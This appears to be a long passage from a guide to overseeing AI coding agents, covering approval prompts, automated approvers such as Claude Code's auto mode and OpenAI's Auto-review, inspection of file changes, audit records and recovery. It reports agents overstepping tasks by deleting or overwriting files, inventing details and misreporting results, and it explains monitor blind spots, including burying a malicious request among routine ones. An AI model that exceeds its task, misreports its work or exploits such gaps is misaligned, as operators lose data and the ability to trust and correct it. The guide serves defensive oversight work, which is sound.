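So far the rule treats each prompt separately, but prompts affect one another. Suppose a job involves a hundred requests, of which five carry the same risk as the contracts and the other 95 resemble the spreadsheet. If the agent asks only about the five, and the reviewer catches harm at the early-session rate of 17%, the prompts save an expected 102 minutes and take just over a minute to read. If it asks about all hundred, and the five serious ones come after the fiftieth, the reviewer catches harm in those at a rate of 5%. The prompts then save an expected total of less than 32 minutes and take 25 minutes to read. Each extra prompt is harmless on its own, but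 together they leave the reviewer less attentive to the serious ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same effect with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a risk score selected 64% of the actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this reviewer by hiding one malicious request among dozens of routine ones.

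Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation, found that the ranking of policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and sent people 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven for actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, no better than people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but reducing the number evidently doesn't make people careful by itself.

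Nobody knows *p* for a particular command, so a harness can't apply the rule exactly. *L* is easier to judge in advance, so the operator can reserve prompts for permanent deletion, overwriting files that have no other copy, sending data outside the organisation, and changing something other people rely on. In the announcement that reports the 13.6%, Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time for them.

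### Measuring the catch rate at work

An office that relies on approval should measure its own *q*, since Anthropic's testers may be very different from its staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they reject or edit them. It also recommends presenting test proposals that contain a serious error and blocking the action before it takes effect. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it.

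Harmful requests planted to test reviewers should resemble the accidents that would do the most damage, such as a clean-up that includes a folder still in use. They should arrive both early and late in long sessions, and staff should know that such tests occur. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If people catch 3 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but even that range is enough to show an employer that the approval step is missing most harmful requests.

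## Letting a second model approve changes

If operators miss most harmful requests, an automated approver can handle the approval step instead. In the experiment where people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier stopped 89%. But those commands were clearly dangerous as written. Automated approvers do much worse when the operator's request is ambiguous, or when a command's text doesn't show what the command will do.

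### How Claude Code's approver decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026, and the current documentation keeps the same basic order of checks. The operator's rules apply first, and reading and ordinary edits in the working folder skip the classifier. But in auto mode, the harness suspends permissions broad enough to run any program, such as "allow every Python command", because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow permissions, such as running one project's tests, still apply.

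An action that does need a check goes through these steps:

1. The classifier first acts as a fast filter. It answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. The harness stops the action only if this slower stage also says to block it.
3. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block.

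The classifier reads the operator's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, because the agent might persuade the classifier with a claim like "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it put the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it removed the operator's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

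The classifier can't check facts because it doesn't see results. If an operator says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It also can't determine whether a folder called "drafts" holds spare copies or the only ones. Anthropic has since added one exception. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs Git's status check and passes the result to the classifier, which helps only in folders that use Git.

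Anthropic's description of the input covers checks that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now runs the checks as part of the agent's model requests.

### Error rates, and what 52 cases can show

Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for both stages together:

| Test | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
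| 52 real overeager actions | Allowing a harmful action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowing a harmful action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate to get a classifier that rarely interrupts.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an operator worried about files, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.17 × 0.83/52), or about 5.2 percentage points. That gives a rough 95% interval of 7% to 27%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% figure is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

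The interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so actions nobody noticed are missing. It also used these cases to tune the filter and to choose what the classifier reads, which tends to make the result better than it would be on new cases.

Later tests on different material gave lower miss rates. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising known ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

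The same announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. This isn't strong evidence, because false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Reading too much consent into a request

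Most of the misses Anthropic examined resembled the "clean up the PR" case, in which the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the operator. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error. Suppose an operator lets the agent delete one duplicate invoice, and an hour later the agent tries to delete forty files it has labeled as duplicates. The classifier could wrongly apply the invoice approval to those files.

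Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier's current rules are stricter about what an approval must name. The later miss rates of 11% and 7% don't show whether the stricter rules solved the problem, because they were measured on clearly dangerous commands and deliberate attacks.

Besides naming the action and its target, operators can state a limit, such as "don't delete anything until I've checked the list". According to Anthropic, the classifier treats this as a reason to block even actions it would normally allow, until the operator lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so both the agent and the classifier lose it if compaction removes it.

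### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that make consent hard to judge. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task in running and deploying software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open what the agent should act on, how much the action could affect, or how risky it was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one's outcome with a reference answer.

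Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of all actions. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the harmless ones. For these requests, the operator could learn almost nothing from a block about whether the action was dangerous.

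The published percentages fit a total of 142 dangerous actions, of which 115 went through: 64 that the classifier reviewed and allowed, and 51 edits that it never received. If so, 36% of the dangerous actions would have gone through even with a perfect classifier. Auto mode's miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%. When the expected command wasn't available, agents edited the files where a program keeps its records, which had much the same effect.

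These rates shouldn't replace the 17% as a forecast for everyday work. Ji and colleagues say their figure reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. More than half of the actions in their test seem to have been dangerous, which would be extraordinary in an office. Agents are also more likely to edit files when a command is missing. Still, people do give vague instructions at work, and auto mode offered little protection when the instructions in the test were vague.

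Anthropic's August announcement, which reviews the evidence for auto mode, doesn't mention the test. Some newer rules address ambiguous targets. For example, the classifier now blocks a command to force-delete a folder when the command gives the location only as a variable whose value the classifier can't find. Ordinary edits in the working folder still skip the check.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar approver, but it checks fewer actions. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or using a blocked network connection. A shell command that deletes files inside the working folder runs without review, whereas Claude Code would normally send that command to its classifier.

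OpenAI's reviewer is another Codex agent. It reads the operator's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, and it can look things up without changing anything. Anthropic withholds the agent's updates and the tool results from its reviewer. Seeing them helps OpenAI's reviewer check where a job number came from, but it also means a persuasive agent or a planted instruction could influence the reviewer.

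Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so nobody reviewed them.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the 7 refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

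Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. That suggests a false-block rate of 0.9% if every user approval was correct, and a lower rate if some were mistaken.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, and missed 9.7%. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's classifier, which was tested on real cases. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty. Auto-review refused 99.3% of planted instructions to run remote code or send secrets out, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, though operators who lost files might disagree.

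Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 attacks that planted instructions in material the agent would read. Each attack ran ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even in bypass mode, where the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the gap comes from the models themselves. When Codex had full access and no reviewer, the success rate was 19.03%, so its restrictions and reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

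Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review, and the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder but deleted the real one by mistake. A reviewer might have caught this, but a sandbox that protected the home directory would have blocked the deletion even if a reviewer had judged the command safe.

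### Running the command before approving it

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approvers both judge an action mainly from text, but the text may be the same whether the action is safe or not. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, an ordinary pair of commands that deletes the products of an earlier build and rebuilds the program. What `clean` deletes depends on the Makefile, a project file that lists the steps. It deletes only the build products in one folder, but the source code and Git history in another.

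The researchers built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated copy of the workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and access to secrets. For small text files the report also includes what changed. The typical report is under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 for the full record.
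4. A model reads the operator's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changed workspace and releases the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The report for the destructive `make clean` would list the deleted source files, and the approver could block the command before the loss became permanent.

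The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built from test material by Zhong and colleagues, contains the paired tasks mentioned earlier. In 102 of these tasks, a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and each has a harmless twin that should never be blocked. The table shows how often each arrangement ended in harm.

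| Arrangement | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, with the agent reviewing its own changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The six existing systems in the comparison had harm rates of 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext. TS-Guard, a safety model, had the 94.1% rate, which was worse than having no approver. It blocked 39% of the agent's commands but stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the tasks. It may have blocked the commands that an agent would use to inspect a suspicious tool.

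Seeing a command's effects helped Caper's approver more than being strict did. When the approver read only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the tasks' harmless counterparts. Adding a report of the observed effects reduced those figures to 7.8% and 1.0%. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts.

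The comparison with auto mode used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. Caper used the same two models, so the drop from 62.7% to 6.9% inside Claude Code is good evidence that observing effects helps. But the result isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails with the models Anthropic supplies. The YoloFS figure also counts harm in changes that were still waiting for review, which a person could reject in normal use.

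Caper's advantage over auto mode is smaller or absent for some of the losses that matter most here. Of SABER's tasks about destroying data, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. For tasks about destroying file systems, the rates were 10.6% and 14.9%. Caper did much better on leaked information (4.3% against 18.5%) and code tampering (2.6% against 17.5%). Each category has about a hundred tasks or fewer, and each system attempted each task once, so small differences may be due to chance.

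Caper also has limits that a better approver model wouldn't remove:

- It can't undo an effect outside the isolated workspace, such as a message sent or a record changed in an online accounting system. For this reason it runs commands with the network off, which rules out trying a job that depends on a live service.
- It observes one run. A program could behave well in the test and cause harm later, or detect that it is in a sandbox.
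- It checks shell commands but not the agent's built-in editing tools, so it doesn't close the gap that Ji and colleagues found.

The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the approver typically takes another three seconds to decide. The total is less than the fifteen seconds a careful person might spend on a prompt.

### A thousand actions, five of them harmful

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful, and every one goes to an approver. The expected results depend heavily on which test supplies the rates:

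| Approver and source of the rates | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person, Anthropic's planted commands | 4.3 | Unknown |
| Classifier, the same planted commands | 0.6 | Not measured in that test |
| Person, Yan's simulated assistant | 2.0 | About 60 |
| Classifier, Anthropic's real actions | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.5 on the 52-case interval) | 4 |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 4.1 | About 200 |

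Only the top two rows compare a person and a model on the same commands, and the model does much better. The other rows come from different tasks with different definitions of harmful, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. The last row also assumes the same share of unreviewed edits as in the stress test.

Manual approval would take more than four hours at fifteen seconds a prompt. At Anthropic's rates for real actions, the classifier would block about eight actions, four of them harmless. An operator reviewing the blocks should expect roughly half to be false alarms, even though the false-block rate is only 0.4%. Harmful actions are so rare in this example that a small error rate on the 995 harmless ones produces about as many blocks as the harmful ones do.

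The estimate of 0.9 also depends on the classifier checking every harmful action. If two of the five were overwrites made with the built-in editing tool in the working folder, both would run unchecked. About 17% of the other three would also run, for a total of roughly 2.5 harmful actions.

### What to keep when a model approves

An operator who delegates approval should keep some refusals that no model can waive. Anthropic's Claude Code has two settings with similar names. A "hard deny" rule is written in plain language, and the classifier must enforce it whatever the operator says, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. A deny rule in the permission settings takes effect before the classifier receives anything, so a wrong judgement can't override it, but it matches only the commands or files it names.

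The operator can also require a person to decide on particular actions while a model handles the rest. In Claude Code, these are "ask" rules, and they also take effect before the classifier. They suit rare, high-stakes actions that justify a prompt, but they can miss a command written in an unusual way. For example, a rule for `git push` doesn't match the same command with an option inserted after `git`.

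Anyone who edits the classifier's lists needs to include the entry `"$defaults"`, because otherwise the new list replaces the built-in one. An office that adds a single hard-deny rule without that entry could delete the standard rule against sending data out.

A record of blocked actions lets the operator see what the agent tried to do and correct false alarms. Claude Code lists refused actions in its permissions menu, where the operator can mark one for another attempt. The list omits refusals caused by the classifier failing to give a usable answer. In Codex, the operator can approve one refused action for one retry, but OpenAI notes that the retry goes back through Auto-review, which can refuse it again. An operator who is sure the action should go ahead may have to run the command personally. Neither list shows harmful actions that the approving model allowed.

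Repeated blocks should return the decision to a person, because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to be approved. If the approver misses 17% of harmful attempts and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83^*k*. That is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. These figures are too high, because real attempts resemble one another and an approver that refuses one will probably refuse the next, but the risk still rises with each attempt.

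Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the second model blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the operator can't change those limits. Codex ends the current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The safeguard is weaker when nobody is present. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run at the limit. According to the current documentation for permission modes, however, a run that has no way to ask a person continues without performing the blocked action. Someone who schedules such a job overnight should arrange an alert, which could be sent by a small program that Claude Code can run at each refusal.

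Finally, the operator must be able to take back the power to approve changes during a job. In a Claude Code terminal session, pressing Shift+Tab once switches from auto mode to Manual. If the classifier is still evaluating an action at that moment, the harness discards any verdict that wouldn't have been requested in Manual mode and prompts the operator instead. The right time to switch is before the agent starts working on files that have no other copy.

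## Inspecting what the agent did

Any approver will miss some harmful changes, and ordinary edits in the working folder often go through without approval, so someone has to inspect the files afterwards.

An operator who discovers that an agent deleted `prices-old.xlsx` can't tell from that fact alone whether anything went wrong. To judge a change, they need to know:

- which files the agent created, changed, moved or deleted, including any outside the working folder
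- what each file contained before and after
- which command or tool call made the change
- which request the change was meant to serve
- what the agent read, and what it sent elsewhere

Operators can use a file's earlier contents to see whether anything was lost, and the command the agent ran to help work out whether the same mistake affected other files. They also need the original request to judge the change, because a deletion that is right in a clean-up job may be wrong in a formatting job.

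### Why the agent's summary isn't a record

The agent's closing summary is the easiest thing to read, but it comes from the model that may have made the mistake. In most of the harmful cases Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's own account contained no warning.

A person who checks only the agent's text can easily miss an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's log listing three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart on the website held only two.

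Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification has to compare the observed state with the task, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. For files, this means using a program the agent doesn't control to compare the folder with an earlier copy. The agent's summary is still useful as a claim to check. If the agent reports updating 12 files and the comparison shows that 300 changed, the operator knows there is a problem.

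The harness's record of tool calls is more reliable than the agent's summary, but it includes only the calls and their output. If a script deletes files without printing anything, the record may contain just the script's name and an empty result.

### Five forms of inspection

| Form | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live stream of steps | The order of events, while the operator can still intervene | Effects that a command doesn't print | Someone has to watch the whole job |
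| Plan beforehand | What the agent intends to do | Decisions that come up during the work | A few minutes, before the job |
| Line-by-line comparison | Exactly what changed in a text file | Files it doesn't track, and everything the agent read | Grows with the number of changes |
| Report of effects per command | Which command changed which files | Whether the operator wanted the effect | High if the operator reads every report |
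| Batch review at the end | The net result of the whole job | Intermediate steps | One sitting, which may be long |

A live stream of the agent's work helps only if somebody is watching, and people often don't want to watch. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later. Another participant found it hard to follow along again after missing a point.

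A plan can't include a decision that nobody foresaw. When the agent in that study couldn't find a child's ticket price, for example, it often estimated one.

Programmers usually compare files with Git. But Zhong and colleagues note that Git misses files outside the project and files on the project's ignore list, which are often sensitive or very large. Tools that compare lines of text also can't directly compare Word files or spreadsheets.

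Their own file system, YoloFS, offers the last two forms. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command and lists what that command changed. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents with this information detected and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the goal. A person could make the same mistake, because a list of effects doesn't show which of them the operator wanted.

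At the end of a session, YoloFS lists the net changes. In one example, the list shows that a script added an attacker's key to the file that controls remote logins, deleted a security log and replaced the shell's start-up file. An experienced user would recognise the attack from these three lines. But a net list omits any temporary file that the agent created and later deleted, even if the agent sent the contents somewhere before deleting it. YoloFS's journal records reads that YoloFS blocked or asked about, but apparently not reads that its rules allowed.

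The batch review is the best place to start, because it covers the whole job and the operator can do it at a convenient time. The reports for individual commands are more useful for tracing the cause of a change that looks wrong.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that can browse websites, run code and work with files. It displays a trace, a list of the agent's steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

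In the first study, participants ran three agent tasks at once: putting a pizza in a shopping cart, saving a list of tuna recipes to a file, and comparing the prices of annual and daily aquarium tickets. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 price comparisons. In six of the comparisons, the agent estimated the child's ticket price. Three people noticed, but none found the correct answer. Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive.

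The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes.
- **Citation** gave a short written justification with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants judged finished answers to questions that required web research. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

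| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is about six answers, and each display had its own tasks, so the display may not have caused the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable and still contain a bad step. "Copy the documents, then delete the originals" sounds fine, but the agent that destroyed 110 legal documents had copied only empty placeholders.

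The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. The researchers combined the specification with the full trace in one display and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each person checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

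| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display may have saved time, but it didn't help people find more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

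With so few participants, the 95% intervals for the effects on accuracy, time and overall confidence all include zero. The interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the estimate is based on only about 11 ratings per display. If a larger study confirmed this rise, it would be a serious drawback, because a confident reviewer has little reason to check again.

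One likely cause is the row of green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a green mark. A display for file changes could avoid this by checking the files themselves, since software can test a requirement such as "no files deleted" without using the trace.

These were web questions with definite answers, so the percentages don't transfer directly to file changes. Many participants also redid the task themselves, which is rarely practical after a long job. Half the answers were wrong, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers at work see fewer errors and may well catch a smaller share of them.

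### Catching a failure live or diagnosing it afterwards

Some offices may want a second model to do the inspection. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well models can catch another agent's failure during a job and diagnose it afterwards. All the overseers in this test are models, so it is weak evidence of how well people would do.

The working agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. In the diagnosis test, the overseer read a complete run, knew that it had failed, and chose one step to replace with a different action. The software then restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. It did this five times. The score was

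*success rate after the correction* − *success rate after replaying the original action*.

The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

In the live test, the overseer saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs:

| Overseer | Diagnosis afterwards | Live intervention |
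|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 points | 45.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 points | 35.5 points |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is too large to attribute to chance. The model tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. An office that wants a model to watch jobs live should therefore test it live, since a model that explains past failures well won't necessarily intervene well.

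Each of the five live overseers intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. They were evidently good at recognising when a run was going wrong, but they often intervened at the wrong time or made the wrong correction.

The diagnosis scores probably overstate how useful inspection is in practice, because the models had the information that something had gone wrong, which an operator opening a folder after a job usually lacks.

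More than half of the valid corrections in the diagnosis test (419 of 792) made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy document or another page of orders. Operators can't find this kind of mistake just by comparing files, because a price list may look consistent even though the agent never opened the memo that changed the prices. This is another reason to keep a record of what the agent read.

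### What workplace records contain

Someone who notices a wrong price in November may need to know what an agent did in August. The settings somebody chose before the job determine whether they can find out. Anthropic keeps or offers several quite different records for its desktop agents.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as a plain-text file in the user's home directory. The transcript includes any file contents and command output that passed through a tool, including any passwords the agent read. Transcripts are kept for 30 days by default, though those from Claude Desktop or Cowork sessions normally stay until someone sets a limit. The user can delete the transcripts or stop Claude Code from writing them. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, so an agent running with the operator's privileges could presumably alter or delete its record unless a sandbox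 or rule prevented it.

Administrators can also retrieve transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies records to an employer's review software. The API originally excluded desktop agents. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers that includes them, and Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* dates the beta to 11 August 2026.

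Anthropic records these transcripts on its own servers, so an agent can't change them by editing files on the operator's machine. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that they record the exchange between the user's machine and Claude, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude runs a script that changes 300 files, the transcript contains the command and any output it returned. By default, the service shortens each tool input or text result to 10,000 bytes, and it leaves out images and PDFs.

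The service doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use a Claude Console API key or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also has nothing from before the employer turned it on.

Cowork can separately send a stream of events to the employer's own server. Each event has an identifier that helps a reviewer connect an action with the user's prompt. An administrator must set up this export, and current versions leave out shell commands and the file paths given to tools unless the employer opts in.

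The audit log is the least useful record for inspecting what the agent did. Anthropic describes it as a list of who did what and when, without prompts or responses.

| Record | Where it is | Could the agent alter it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local transcript | The user's home directory | Probably, with the operator's privileges | 30 days by default |
| Compliance API transcript of a desktop session | Anthropic's servers | Not by changing local files | Six years by default; 30 days under Anthropic's health-privacy configuration |
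| Cowork event stream | The employer's server | Not by changing local files, once sent | The employer decides |
| Audit log export | Anthropic's servers, until someone exports it | Not by changing local files | Covers the past 180 days |

Anthropic advises administrators to set up recording before staff get access, because nobody can recover missing records later. It also warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". Transcripts can contain private prompts and unmasked passwords, so the employer has to decide who may read them.

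With any supplier's agent, an administrator can test in a few minutes whether the office's records capture the agent's file changes. The administrator has the agent change one disposable file with its editing tool and another with a script, then looks for both changes in every record the office relies on. Even a complete log can't replace an earlier copy of the files, because the log may not include their full contents before the change.

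### A session that changed 300 files

Suppose an office moves, and someone asks an agent to replace the old address in the office's letter templates. The agent changes 300 files. Checking them at twenty seconds each would take 100 minutes. If the files are listed alphabetically, an important deletion might come after more than two hundred nearly identical address changes.

Reviewers are much more likely to catch problems if software sorts the changes first. For example, it could compare the files with a copy from before the session and list 6 deletions and 4 changes outside the templates folder separately from 290 edits inside it.

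1. **Deletions.** The request didn't call for any, so the reviewer opens the earlier copy of each file and finds the command that removed it. At two minutes each, this takes 12 minutes.
2. **Changes outside the folder.** The reviewer asks why an address change needed them. One might be a legitimate edit to a shared letterhead, while another might have changed the settings of an unrelated program. This takes about 8 minutes.
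3. **The rest.** Software separates the 270 files in which only the address changed from the 20 in which something else changed as well. The reviewer reads the 20 at a minute each, then spends five minutes checking the new address and the names of the other 270 files.

The total is 45 minutes, and the riskiest files get the most time. Overwritten files count as edits, so any file in the third group that is now empty or has lost much of its text should be grouped with the deletions.

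A reviewer who reads only a random sample of the edits can miss damaged files. If 5 of 270 files are damaged, a reviewer who reads 30 has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 5. Software can check all 270 for unexpected changes, although it can't tell whether the new address is correct.

The comparison has to cover every location the agent could change, or the second group will look empty when it isn't. The comparison also doesn't show what the agent read or sent, so the reviewer needs the session transcript and preferably a record of network connections.

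### Planting an unrequested change

An office can test its review of finished work the way it tests approvals, by planting a change that nobody requested.

1. A colleague takes a copy of a finished job and its records, and checks that the job is otherwise correct.
2. The colleague adds one unrequested change to the copy, such as a different payment deadline in one letter template. They add a matching entry to the copied records, so the reviewer can trace the change as they would in a real job.
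3. The reviewer gets the original request, the usual tools and the usual amount of time. They know that the office runs such tests, but not which jobs contain a planted change.
4. The reviewer decides whether to accept the job, lists anything unrequested, and rates their confidence from 1 to 7.
5. The colleague records whether the reviewer found the change and how long the review took.

The office should repeat the test with a deletion, an overwritten file and a change outside the folder, since a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and poor at another. Some jobs should contain no planted change, so the office can measure how often reviewers reject good work.

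If a reviewer misses the change to the payment deadline and rates their confidence at 6, the office should first check whether the change was visible in the display. It should then try another way of sorting or showing the changes and repeat the test with a different job. Telling the reviewer to be more careful probably won't help much.

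## Undoing what the agent did

A reviewer who finds that an agent has emptied a price list needs a backup that includes the file, was made before the change, and survived the rest of the agent's work. In the September case, for example, most of the developer's Git data did not survive.

### Where an earlier version might survive

| Means of recovery | What it records | What it misses | Can the agent destroy it? |
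|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle bin | Files that someone deletes from the desktop | Overwritten files and most files that a command deletes | Yes, by emptying it |
| The agent product's checkpoints | Usually files that the agent's editing tools change | Often anything a shell command changes | Usually, if it has the operator's privileges |
| Version control, such as Git | Files as they were at each commit | Uncommitted work, ignored files and files outside the project | The local history, yes; a copy on a server only with a login that can rewrite it |
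| File-system snapshots | A whole disk or folder tree at set times | Work since the last snapshot | Usually only with administrator privileges |
| Separate backup | Whatever somebody chose to copy, at set times | Work since the last backup | Only if it can write to the backup |
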